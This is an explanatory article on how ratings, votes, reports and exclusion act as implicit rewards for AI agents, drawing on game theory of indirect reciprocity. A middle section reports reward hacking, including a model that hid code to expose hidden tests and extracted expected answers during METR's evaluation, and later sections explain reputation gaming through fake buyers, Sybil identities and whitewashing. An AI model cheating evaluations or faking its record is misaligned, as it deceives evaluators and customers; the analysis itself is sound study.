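# Reputation, downvotes and exclusion as implicit rewards for AI agents

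## What social feedback is and how it can act as a reward

In a network of AI agents, social feedback is whatever other parties do in response to an agent's behaviour, such as rating it, voting on its posts, reporting it to a moderator or no longer dealing with it. An AI agent here means a program, usually built on a large language model, that buys, sells, posts, hires other programs or otherwise acts on someone's behalf. These responses can leave the agent better or worse off. An implicit reward is a gain or loss that reaches an agent through how others treat it, rather than through an objective its designer wrote down.

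Social feedback matters most where agents deal with strangers. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect markets in which agents trade with one another faster than people can supervise. In one of their scenarios, a robot pays a second robot to do a nearby job, and the second robot pays an online agent for information on whether the price is fair. The second robot has the old problem of not being able to tell whether information is any good before buying it, so it has to go by how the seller has behaved before.

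Suppose an agent buys datasets for its customers and charges a fee. One week it keeps half of their money and sends them junk data. They give it low ratings, and some of the next week's potential customers go elsewhere.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, give a purely theoretical model of this situation. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the agent's standing: F is its average rating, and M (the "maturity" of its record) measures how much recent evidence stands behind that rating. Business grows with both and is zero if either is zero. Each period the rating moves part of the way towards the latest feedback:

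new F = (1 − λ) × old F + λ × latest feedback

where λ sets how much recent conduct counts.

As a hypothetical example, suppose weekly business is 1,000 × F × M dollars, with F at 0.9 and M at 0.8. Customers then entrust the agent with $720 a week, and a 10% fee earns it $72. If it cheats one week, it pockets $360. Customers respond with feedback of zero, which, with λ at 0.2, lowers its rating F to 0.72. Business falls to $576 and the fee to $57.60. If the agent then returns to honest work that customers rate at 0.9, the gap in its rating closes by a fifth each week. If M stays fixed, the agent loses a total of $72 in fees over the whole recovery.

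The agent's objective didn't mention ratings, but cheating still cost it $72. It came out $216 ahead anyway, so the penalty was far too small to make cheating unprofitable. Whether such a penalty outweighs the gain depends on how sharply customers react, how much the agent's later income counts, and how easily it can return under another name.

### Four signals

The rating in this example is a reputation score, which summarises past judgements of an identity. A buyer rates a job, the marketplace adds that rating to an average, and later buyers use the average to choose a seller, which affects the seller's income. Most of the penalty therefore comes from people who never met the unhappy customer. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, the same score attracts more business when it is based on a long record than when it is based on a few jobs. Scores can also be private. *Reputation as a Solution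 to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which each language-model agent keeps its own assessment of every agent it has dealt with. Each assessment consists of about a sentence of description and a number from −1 to 1.

A vote is a judgement on a single item, such as a post or an answer. When readers vote an item down, the platform usually ranks it lower, so fewer readers see it and its author gets less of whatever it wanted readers for, such as replies, customers or influence. Many platforms also add up the votes an account has received into a running total, often called karma, and some tie privileges to that total. Voters don't need to have done business with the agent, and voting takes almost no effort, so a vote carries less information than a paying customer's rating, but a platform can collect many more votes.

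Reports work differently because they are complaints to a party that can remove a post, freeze a payment or suspend an account. Even an accurate report doesn't change the agent's payoff until a moderator or an automatic rule imposes a penalty. The loss then tends to come all at once.

Exclusion cuts an agent off from partners or from the whole group. A platform can exclude an agent by closing its account, and partners can do it one at a time, with no authority involved. In RepuNet, each agent decides after an encounter whether to keep the other as a possible future partner. Gossip, meaning information about an absent agent that passes from one agent to another, can also end a tie, because an agent that hears something bad about a former partner reconsiders the connection. Gossip alone can't create a tie with a stranger, since Ren and colleagues require a direct encounter for that.

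The excluded agent loses the profit on every deal it no longer makes. It also loses the means of repair, because an agent without partners collects no new ratings. This makes exclusion a much heavier sanction than a bad mark, and a mistaken exclusion much harder to undo. (A sanction, here and below, is any act that makes an agent worse off for what it did.)

### Three routes from feedback to behaviour

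A change in payoff doesn't automatically change what an agent does. It can do so in three ways, which are easy to confuse because they can all lead to the same behaviour.

One way social feedback can influence an agent is through foresight. When choosing, the agent works out that cheating will lower its rating and that a lower rating will lose it business. The agent in Gatta and colleagues' model relies entirely on foresight. It compares the income it can expect from staying honest with what it can take now plus what it can earn after restarting from a worse position, and picks the larger. For foresight to work, the agent has to know that others will see and record its conduct, and expect to be around under the same identity when the consequences arrive. Its instructions or training also have to make those consequences matter to its choice. An agent instructed only to finish today's job may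 correctly predict the bad rating but have no reason to avoid it.

The second route is updating, in which feedback later changes the agent or the records it consults. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and behavior that was followed by a high reward becomes more likely. If the reward depends on how others respond, their responses train the agent. This works even if the agent has no concept of a rating, as long as there are enough trials and the reward follows the behavior closely enough for the learning procedure to connect the two.

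An agent can also update through its memory, without changes to the underlying model. RepuNet, for example, works by prompting models and storing the results. Each agent keeps assessments of the other agents and a "self-reputation", which is its own view of how they regard it. After each encounter, RepuNet prompts the model to revise this self-reputation based on what happened, and the agent uses the stored reputations in later decisions.

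The third route is selection, which doesn't require any individual agent to change. Suppose an operator runs a hundred selling agents with slightly different instructions. Every month it shuts down the twenty with the lowest ratings and replaces them with copies of the top twenty. After six months the population may behave quite differently, even though no agent has learned or foreseen anything. The reward here is continued operation, and the operator does the optimising.

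Social feedback has fewer ways to affect a language-model agent with fixed weights. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns its input text into a response. In ordinary use they stay the same between conversations, so yesterday's downvote leaves no trace in the model. It can affect today's behaviour only if something puts it into the text the model processes today, such as a stored note, a displayed score or a message from the operator. Without such a record, the agent can only anticipate ratings, using whatever its training data and instructions contain about them.

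When an agent's weights are fixed, a note in its memory that customers left after a late delivery doesn't make punctuality more likely in the way a training update would. The note is just more text for the model to interpret, and its effect also depends on what the agent is trying to do. It could lead the agent to deliver faster or to give a better excuse. Developers can train the next version on customer ratings, but then the weights are no longer fixed. Operators can also select among fixed-weight agents by choosing which ones to keep, but this doesn't change the agents they keep.

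### The donation game

The dataset seller faced a conflict between its own gain and everyone's. Game theorists call this kind of conflict a social dilemma, in which each agent does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. Most theory of reputation uses a version called the donation game, in which an agent can choose to give up a payoff of c so that another agent gains a larger payoff of b.

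Two agents each decide whether to help the other, with c = 1 and b = 3. In each cell, the first number is the payoff of the agent on the left, and the second is the other agent's payoff.

| | Other helps | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Agent refuses** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent helps, an agent gets 3 by refusing and 2 by helping. If the other refuses, it gets 0 by refusing and −1 by helping. Refusing is better by 1 in both cases, because that is what an agent gives up when it helps. Two agents that each look after themselves therefore get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each.

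This is a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for which Ren and colleagues give the standard conditions. T is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual refusal and S for being exploited. The dilemma requires T > R > P > S (here 3 > 2 > 0 > −1). It also requires 2R > T + S (here 4 > 2), so the pair can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

Within a single round, an agent has no incentive to help. Social feedback creates one by making an agent's treatment in later rounds depend on what it does in this one. If a third agent learns that the first one helped, and helps it for that reason, the first agent has given up 1 and received 3. This is called indirect reciprocity, because the help is returned by a third party. Helping breaks even when it raises the probability of receiving such help once by c/b, or 1/3 here.

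All of that assumes that the third agent's information is right. That agent sees only a score, a vote count or a piece of gossip, not the help itself, so another agent that can produce a good record without helping still collects 3.

### When the score and the conduct come apart

Gaming means raising a score or avoiding a sanction without the conduct the score is meant to measure. The dataset seller could raise its rating by sending better data, but it could also get the same rating by leaving the data unchanged and arranging for friendly accounts to rate it.

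Reward hacking, a related term from machine learning, means that a learning system exploits flaws in its reward, increasing the reward without serving the intended goal. Gaming a score is also reward hacking when the score serves as the training reward, for example when a model learns that flattery gets higher marks than accuracy. The press uses the term more loosely, to include finished models that exploit loopholes in a test. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures reward hacking in this looser sense. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the company's rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates vary too much between models for "language models game their scores" to be a useful generalisation.

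This can badly damage a measurement, as it did when METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's main yardstick is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically take for the tasks that a model completes half of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a roughly even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

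GPT-5.6 Sol often got its results by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same test software.

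The time horizon depended on how METR scored those runs. Counting them as failures, its usual practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because little evidence on the longest tasks remained. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement, and cheating is only one reason. As The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, so high values would be unreliable even for a model that didn't cheat. Still, for the same model and the same runs, counting the cheating runs as successes instead of failures makes the estimate more than twenty times as high.

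METR also cautions that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed trait of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

No other agent was rating the model here, so this is score gaming without the social part. The same problem can easily arise with social feedback, because customers choose agents by their scores and operators copy the agents that score well, and neither group can usually examine how an agent got its score, as METR could. An operator who copies its top-rated sellers will copy those with bought ratings along with the honest ones. This raises the question of when a signal rewards good conduct rather than only the appearance of it.

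## When reputation and exclusion make cooperation pay, in theory

Helping in the donation game leaves the helper better off only if it makes them sufficiently more likely to receive help later, which depends on how many later partners know they helped. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, expressed this as a condition for cooperation to survive among strangers.

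### Image scoring

Under image scoring, observers judge an agent only by whether it helped, whoever the recipient was. Every agent starts with a score of zero, gains a point each time it helps and loses a point each time it refuses. The model pairs agents at random, one as the possible donor of help and the other as the recipient. Two agents hardly ever meet again, so recipients can't repay their donors. Each agent has a fixed threshold and helps any recipient whose score reaches it. At the end of a generation, agents leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. (Among AI agents, operators who copy their best earners would have much the same effect.)

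One simulation had 100 agents, which averaged 2.5 interactions each per generation. Helping raised the recipient's payoff by 1 and lowered the helper's by 0.1. After 166 generations, every remaining agent helped anyone with a reputation score of zero or more and refused everyone else.

The general condition comes from a smaller model in which an agent's score is either good or bad, depending only on what it did the last time it was a donor. Defectors never help, while discriminators help everyone except recipients they know to be bad. A discriminator knows a partner's score with probability q.

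Suppose nearly everyone is a discriminator. An agent that helps pays c when it is the donor and receives b when it is the recipient, so one turn in each role earns it b − c. A defector pays nothing. Once its score is bad, though, the donors who know the score refuse it, and it receives b only from the remaining share, 1 − q. Helping therefore pays better when

b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b.

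With c = 1 and b = 3, the helper earns 2. If half the donors know the defector's record, the defector earns 1.5 and would have earned more by helping. If only a quarter know it, the defector earns 2.25, more than the helper. The two earn the same when a third of donors know the record (q = 1/3).

This comparison leaves out the good score that a new defector has until its first refusal. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds an agent plays must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). In the example, that means 2 rounds if everyone knows every record, 5 if q is 1/2, and 11 if q is 0.4. When q is just above the threshold, cooperation therefore requires agents to play many rounds.

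Group size matters because it affects q. When about ten randomly chosen agents saw each act, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Agents that rely on what they happen to witness could not keep q high in large groups, but a marketplace that publishes every rating could.

### Judging a refusal by its target

Nowak and Sigmund themselves point out a flaw in image scoring. Suppose agent A meets agent B, a known cheat. Cooperation depends on A refusing to help B, but refusing gives A a bad score. A saves 1 by refusing, but if half of all donors check scores, it can expect to lose 1.5 in help before its next chance to restore its score. A therefore does better by helping B.

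Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, concluded from analytical arguments that using image-scoring strategies would not be in an individual's own interest. Under image scoring, a donor gets the same reward for helping whoever the recipient is. If c is what the donor gives up by helping, the donor should help everyone, including defectors, when a good score is worth more than c, and nobody when it is worth less. Helping only recipients with good scores is never strictly the best policy, but it is the only one that keeps defectors out.

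Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, showed that image scoring can't support indirect reciprocity once agents make errors. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) goes further, describing scoring as a norm that leads to a population that always defects. But Nowak and Sigmund's longer simulations, which include mutations, show long periods of cooperation that defectors repeatedly interrupt.

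The fix is to give observers higher-order information, which includes whom an agent helped or refused and that party's own record. Observers can then tell a justified refusal from exploitation. The economist Robert Sugden had already described such a rule, called standing, in 1986. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone else in good standing.

Observers must judge a donor as good or bad in eight situations, since a good or bad donor can help or refuse a good or bad recipient. Donors must choose whether to help in four situations, one for each combination of their own reputation and the recipient's. That makes 2⁸ × 2⁴ = 4,096 combinations of a rule for judging and a rule for acting (*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, 2021). Eight of these combinations keep cooperation stable, meaning that when nearly everyone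 follows the combination, a rare agent that acts differently earns less. They are known as the "leading eight" after a 2004 paper by Ohtsuki and Iwasa and their 2006 paper, *The leading eight*.

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) describes what the eight norms have in common. Good agents help each other and stay good. Anyone who refuses to help a good recipient becomes bad. A good agent can refuse to help a bad one without losing its good reputation, and a bad agent can regain a good reputation by helping a good one. The norms differ on whether helping a bad recipient counts as bad and what should happen when two bad agents meet.

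In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) studied stern judging, the strict member of this family. The table shows the donor's new reputation under stern judging, with image scoring and simple standing (another of the eight) for comparison. Under all three, the donor's previous reputation doesn't affect the new one.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
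|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Under stern judging, A stays good if it refuses to help the cheat and becomes bad if it helps. Glynatsi and colleagues calculate that a good reputation is then worth exactly b, which is 3 here. An agent is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, so on average it is a recipient once before its next act as a donor replaces its reputation. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1, but it secures a good reputation if the recipient is good and forfeits one if the recipient is bad. A self-interested donor therefore now does better by helping good recipients and refusing bad ones.

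Cooperation can remain stable despite frequent errors, provided that everyone shares the same verdict. If the shared verdict is wrong with probability μ, helping a good recipient improves the donor's chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ instead of 1. The condition for stability becomes b/c > 1/(1 − 2μ) for both stern judging and simple standing. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation is stable as long as the verdict is wrong less than a third of the time.

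### When observers disagree

Errors do much more damage when each observer keeps its own list of who is good. Suppose observers P and Q both use stern judging and watch agent A refuse to help agent D. P correctly remembers D as a cheat and marks A good. Q misread D's last act, believes D is good and marks A bad. When agent E then helps A, P marks E good and Q marks E bad, although they saw the same event and applied the same norm.

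The spread of this disagreement is easy to calculate. Under stern judging, two observers who read an act correctly agree about the donor exactly when they agree about the recipient. Let d be the share of agents they disagree about, and e the chance that exactly one of them misreads an act. After every agent has acted once,

new d = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e.

If each observer misreads one act in a hundred, e is about 2%. Starting from full agreement, observers disagree about 28% of agents after 20 rounds and 43% after 50. In the long run they disagree about 50%, the same as if they had tossed coins. Helping is then pointless, because half of the observers approve and half disapprove whatever an agent does.

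Under image scoring, the same two observers would disagree about only 2% of agents, because their judgements would ignore the recipient's record. Higher-order information lets observers recognise a justified refusal, but it also means that an observer's mistake about a recipient affects how that observer judges everyone who deals with the recipient.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) modelled this problem in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. Most of the leading eight norms stopped being stable once observers misperceived acts and didn't share their opinions. Even when one of the eight did evolve, cooperation could fall considerably. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* proves that reputations settle at a unique equilibrium for five common norms, with public or private assessment. Cooperation depends on whether observers agree once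 reputations have settled.

Giving everyone the same information can restore agreement. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a donation game in which no two agents meet twice. If only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did, the only equilibrium is for everyone to refuse every time. If recipients truthfully tell the whole community, cooperation can be an equilibrium, as long as agents care enough about the future. But the model doesn't make recipients tell the truth, and the paper notes that cooperation collapses if they all send untruthful messages.

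Observers can also react less sharply to a single act. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) replaces the good-or-bad label with a graded score. An agent with a long record of helping then loses a point after one misread refusal but still counts as good, so observers treat it the same way even if they disagree about its exact score.

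By this reasoning, a marketplace with one public rating per seller is much better protected from disagreement than a system of private assessments such as RepuNet. The public rating may be no more accurate, but when it is wrong, everyone makes the same mistake and the seller has only one record to repair.

### Groups

Agents often work in teams, where one contribution benefits good and bad members alike. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies reputation in a public goods game. Each member can put 1 into a common pool, which is multiplied by a factor R and shared equally among all members. With three members and R = 2, each contribution returns 2/3 to the contributor, a loss of 1/3. If all three contribute, each gains 1.

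Wei and colleagues checked all 262,144 combinations of a rule for judging and a rule for acting in the three-member game. With R = 2 and error rates of 2%, 656 combinations kept some cooperation stable. The best 128 reached more than 90% of the payoff from full, error-free cooperation, and only those 128 still kept some cooperation stable at R = 1.1. All 128 follow the rule "all good, help; one bad, halt". A member contributes when all the others are good, and a good member withholds its contribution when exactly one of the others is bad. The same pattern held in groups of four.

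It may seem excessive to stop a project because of one bad member, but the arithmetic explains it. If the two good members kept contributing, a defector would collect 4/3 at no cost, while members of fully cooperative groups earn 1. Stopping leaves the defector with nothing. What a good member does when several others are bad matters much less, because such groups are very rare in a population that stops the first defector. In the two-member case the rule reduces to the pattern of the leading eight. (Wei and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, and without further guidance both stayed close to image scoring.)

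The drawback is a high sensitivity to false accusations. When error rates are small, each percentage point of mistaken bad marks lowers the payoff by about 2% of its full-cooperation level, since either of an agent's two partners may be wrongly marked bad. Mistaken good marks barely lower the payoff, although they make it harder to keep defectors out.

Under 12 of the 128 combinations, a population can also get stuck with bad reputations, because agents who have one get little or no chance to recover once good partners are scarce. If the share of good reputations falls below a tipping point, it keeps falling until almost everyone has a bad reputation and nobody contributes. In the case that Wei and colleagues examined in detail, this happened only if mistaken bad marks were more than about twenty times as common as mistaken good ones. They suggest giving agents with bad reputations a fair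 second chance and reducing unfounded accusations.

### Exclusion

A short calculation gives the chance of exclusion that is needed to deter cheating. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

An agent earns v in each round that it has partners. Cheating earns it a one-time extra g. Others detect the cheating with probability p, and if they do, they never deal with the agent again. After each round, the agent's business continues with probability d; otherwise it ends for reasons unrelated to cheating.

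An excluded agent loses v in the next round if there is one, v in the round after that, and so on:

dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d).

Detection happens with probability p, so cheating doesn't pay if

p · d · v/(1 − d) ≥ g.

If mutual help in the donation game yields a profit of v = 2, one refusal saves g = 1, and d = 0.8, then the lost future profit is worth 0.8 × 2/0.2 = 8. Refusing once risks that 8 to gain 1, so it is unprofitable if p is at least 1/8.

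The threshold is the same for an agent that plans to cheat in every round until it is caught. Honest conduct earns 2 per round for an average of five rounds, or 10 in total. Constant cheating earns 3 per round and, at p = 1/8, lasts an average of 3⅓ rounds, so it also earns 10.

The required chance of detection rises from about 2.6% at d = 0.95 to 50% at d = 0.5, and below d = 1/3 even certain detection is not enough. This limit of 1/3 equals c/b. Zhu and colleagues prove that when everyone sees every act, helping only those who have never refused anyone can sustain cooperation if agents value the next round at least c/b as much as the present one. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) gives nearly the same threshold for learning agents that use any of the leading eight norms. Cooperation breaks down if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to help in that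 round, so helping in the round before brings no later benefit, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

The dataset seller gained an extra $288 by cheating and lost only $72 through its lower rating. If its customers had left for good, it would have lost $72 in every later week. If cheating is always detected, that repeated loss is enough to deter the seller, provided its chance of staying in business each week is at least 0.8 and it cannot return under a new name.

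Excluding honest agents by mistake weakens the threat of exclusion. If honest agents also face a 5% chance of exclusion in each round, their future is worth less, so they risk less by cheating. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance of exclusion after cheating must rise from 12.5% to 20% to deter it.

Another advantage of partner choice is that an agent can avoid a cheat without damaging its own score, because it can help someone else instead. In the model in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015), agents can donate to anyone in their group, or to nobody. Partner choice produced almost maximal cooperation, while random pairing with image scoring produced cycles of cooperation and defection. Even a crude score may be good enough when agents are free to choose their partners.

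### Who does the sanctioning?

Somebody has to check records, write reports and turn down business. A second-order free rider cooperates and benefits from the absence of cheats, but leaves this work to others.

In Nowak and Sigmund's model, the second-order free riders are agents that help everybody. When there are no defectors, these agents behave exactly like discriminators and earn the same, so their share can grow by chance. Defectors can return once the share of discriminators falls below a critical level, which is one half with b = 3, c = 1, full knowledge of records and five rounds on average. This process causes the cycles in the simulations, and cooperation lasted much longer without unconditional helpers.

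If checking records lowers an agent's payoff at all, agents that don't check earn strictly more, and their share grows by selection instead of chance. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016) describe how easily such "cost evaders" can destabilise a cooperative population. Their proposed solution includes assessing the evaders themselves.

The size of the problem depends on the sanction. Refusing help in the donation game saves the donor c, so once the norm protects the donor's reputation, the donor does better by sanctioning than by not sanctioning. In a market, however, a seller who turns away a customer with a bad record loses the profit on that sale, and a competitor may make the sale instead.

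Fines, where the punisher gives up some of its own payoff to reduce someone else's, are even harder to sustain. In the analysis by Glynatsi and colleagues, a self-interested agent punishes only if doing so raises its chance of a good reputation, compared with merely refusing, by enough to make up for the lost payoff. If a good reputation is worth 3 and punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 1, that chance has to rise by more than a third. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, found that costly punishment is seldom the efficient choice.

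Stern judging deals with part of this by giving a bad reputation to anyone who helps a bad recipient, so lenient agents lose their own good reputation. But observers still have to judge, and they get no reward under the norm for judging carefully. A platform can pay moderators out of its fees. The platform then bears the cost, and its income depends on the market, but its interests may differ from those of its users.

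### Why universal defection remains possible

These conditions describe when cooperation can last once enough agents practise it, but they don't guarantee cooperation. If nobody looks at records, a good record brings no help, and an agent that helps only loses c. Everyone refusing to help is therefore also an equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues find that this equilibrium survives public gossip, and Wei and colleagues find it stable under every norm in their group game. In the exclusion formula, it corresponds to p = 0, because nobody acts on what they detect.

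For image scoring, Nowak and Sigmund calculate how many discriminators it takes to escape. When only defectors and discriminators are present, the discriminators' share must exceed

(c/bq) × (N + 1)/(N − 1),

where N is the average number of rounds. With b = 3, c = 1, q = 1 and N = 5, this is one half. With very long-lived agents it approaches one third. A new marketplace in which 20% of agents check records would slide towards defection, and the same marketplace with 60% would move towards cooperation, although the payoffs and the rating system are identical in both.

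The theory also leaves open which conduct agents will reward. The exclusion condition contains a gain, a loss and two probabilities, and it works for any act a group decides to punish. It can hold for sellers who shun anyone who undercuts an agreed price as easily as for customers who shun cheats.

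## When gaming a reputation pays, in theory

The conditions for cooperation so far take for granted that a good record comes from good conduct. Suppose instead that an agent can get the same record in two ways. The record is worth V to the agent. Earning it through honest work costs c. Faking it costs m, plus a penalty L that the agent suffers with probability p. Faking is the cheaper route if

m + pL < c.

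Suppose, using invented numbers, that c = 1, m = 0.2 and L = 5. Faking then costs 0.7 if p is 0.1, which is less than honest work, and 1.2 if p is 0.2, which is more. The two cost the same at p = 0.16.

The value of a high rating, V, doesn't appear in the condition. A marketplace that sends more business to highly rated sellers raises V by the same amount for honest sellers and cheats. This can attract only cheats. With p at 0.1, for example, raising V from 0.5 to 0.8 makes faking worthwhile, while honest work still isn't.

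V matters again if an agent that gets caught also loses the score, because it then loses L + V in total. With V = 5 and p = 0.1, the expected loss from faking is 0.2 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.2, so the agent does better by working honestly. A valuable score gives some protection against faking, but only if the agent can't easily get another one.

### Whitewashing

Whitewashing means dropping a damaged identity and returning under a new one. In the exclusion condition, an excluded agent lost all its future profit, dv/(1 − d). If a fresh start costs k, including any fees and any poor treatment of newcomers, the agent never has to lose more than k. The condition for deterring it becomes

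p × (the smaller of k and dv/(1 − d)) ≥ g.

With v = 2, d = 0.8 and g = 1, exclusion meant a loss of 8, so a one-in-eight chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. With k = 2, the chance has to be at least one in two, and with k = 0.5, even certain detection isn't enough. The dataset seller gained an extra $288 by cheating, so a new name has to cost it at least $288 to deter cheating, however long customers remember the old one.

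*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how free name changes affect a whole community. Players meet at random and play what amounts to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name. After each round, a share α of the players leaves permanently and newcomers replace them.

Full cooperation is stable when names are permanent, because players can refuse to help anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. But if players can freely change names, one can refuse to help, gain 1, and come back as a newcomer whom everyone trusts. The remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by helping the veterans they meet, who sometimes refuse to help in return.

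When α is 0.1 and the population is large, veterans have to refuse newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. A newcomer then averages −0.05 in its first round, while a veteran averages 1.06, a difference of 1.11. A cheat has a 90% chance of remaining long enough to lose that amount, so its expected loss is 1, equal to its gain from cheating.

The dues lower the average payoff per round from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 here. Most of the players who pay them have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Charging newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would spare few of them, because in a large population somebody cheats by mistake in almost every round.

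An entry fee can replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter wealthy players can exclude poor ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a fee matters only a hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones. With α at 0.1, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop a wealthy player from cheating and re-entering. Poor players would stay out, because each expects to earn at most 10 in its lifetime.

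Friedman and Resnick prefer to solve this with a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary signs at most one name per person for each marketplace, using a cryptographic method that keeps it from seeing which name it signed. Others refuse to deal with anyone without a signed name. This restores full cooperation without revealing who anyone is, but the intermediary has to recognise people who come back for a second name. A software agent has no body or birth certificate to check, so the identifier would have to belong to its operator.

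### Sybil attacks

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities at once to vote for, rate or vouch for itself, whereas a whitewasher uses them one after another. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that such attacks are always possible without a logically centralised authority, except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination. For example, a marketplace could make every identity solve a computational puzzle, but this limits an attacker to one identity only if the attacker has no more computing power than anyone else.

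Simple ways of counting customers offer almost no protection against fake buyers. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyses markets in which agents pay one another on public ledgers. When an attacker's fake buyers pay its own shop, the attacker keeps the money except for the transaction fees. If the market ranks sellers by their number of distinct buyers, a hundred fake buyers cost the attacker a hundred fees.

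A market could instead count only buyers who share a supplier with the customer asking for a recommendation. Each fake buyer then has to make one extra payment to that supplier, but the payment can be tiny. Weighting buyers by how much they spend makes the attack cheaper, because a single fake buyer that has paid the supplier a fraction of a cent can "spend" any amount at the attacker's shop. The whole attack then costs little more than two fees.

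### False praise, false reports and retaliation

Real customers can also give false ratings. A seller can pay for praise, as happens with fake reviews on human platforms, and an honest rating usually earns the rater nothing. A critic also bears the whole risk of retaliation, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder urged users to leave negative feedback when it was warranted, apparently because they were holding back for fear of getting it in return. If a platform hides both parties' ratings until both are in, neither can answer a bad rating with another in the same deal, but either can still retaliate in a later one.

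A false report can be profitable when the target is a competitor, because the reporter may gain the sales the target loses. It can do even more damage in teams that stop all contributions when one member is bad.

Fines for rejected reports discourage false accusations, but they also discourage honest reporters who can't prove their case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that moderators accept 70% of honest reports and 10% of false ones. With a fine of 2 and no reward, an honest reporter loses 0.6 on average. Adding a reward of 1 for accepted reports turns this into a gain of 0.1. A false reporter then loses 1.7 on average, so lying is profitable only if a successful report takes business worth more than 17 from the rival. The scheme depends on moderators being good at telling honest reports from false ones.

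For ratings of quality, there is often no moderator who knows the truth. Paying raters for agreeing with each other can reward false reports, as in a simple example from Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*. A product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time with a high-quality product and 45% of the time with a low-quality one. By Bayes' rule, a buyer who has a bad experience should expect the next buyer to have a good one with probability 54%. A buyer paid for agreement would therefore expect to earn more by reporting a good experience.

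The peer-prediction method fixes this by treating each report as a forecast of another buyer's report. The platform calculates that another buyer has a 71% chance of reporting "good" if the first buyer reports "good", and a 54% chance if the first buyer reports "bad". It pays the first buyer the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other buyer's actual report, plus a constant to keep payments positive. Without the constant, a buyer who had a bad experience can expect a score of −0.69 for telling the truth and −0.76 for lying, so honesty is the best response if others are honest.

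The margin is small, though, and the platform would have to multiply the payments by about 15 to outweigh a $1 bribe for a false rating. Raters also score higher in an equilibrium where everyone reports "good" regardless of experience (−0.34) than when all are honest (−0.63 on average). Loiseau considers such equilibria less likely. That may be right for buyers who don't know each other, but many copies of the same language model could more easily converge on the same answer.

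### Spending a good record on one large fraud

An agent can also earn its record honestly and then exploit it by cheating. In the exclusion example, the future was worth 8 to an agent with good partners. If cheating on one order brings in 10, the agent gains by cheating even if everyone is certain to find out and nobody ever deals with it again. Having to build the record first doesn't deter the agent, because the honest deals were profitable too.

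A good record attracts larger orders, which increase the gain from cheating but may not increase the value of the agent's future business. Buyers also get no warning from ratings that count every deal equally, since an agent with 99 honest $1 sales and one $1,000 fraud has 99% positive ratings.

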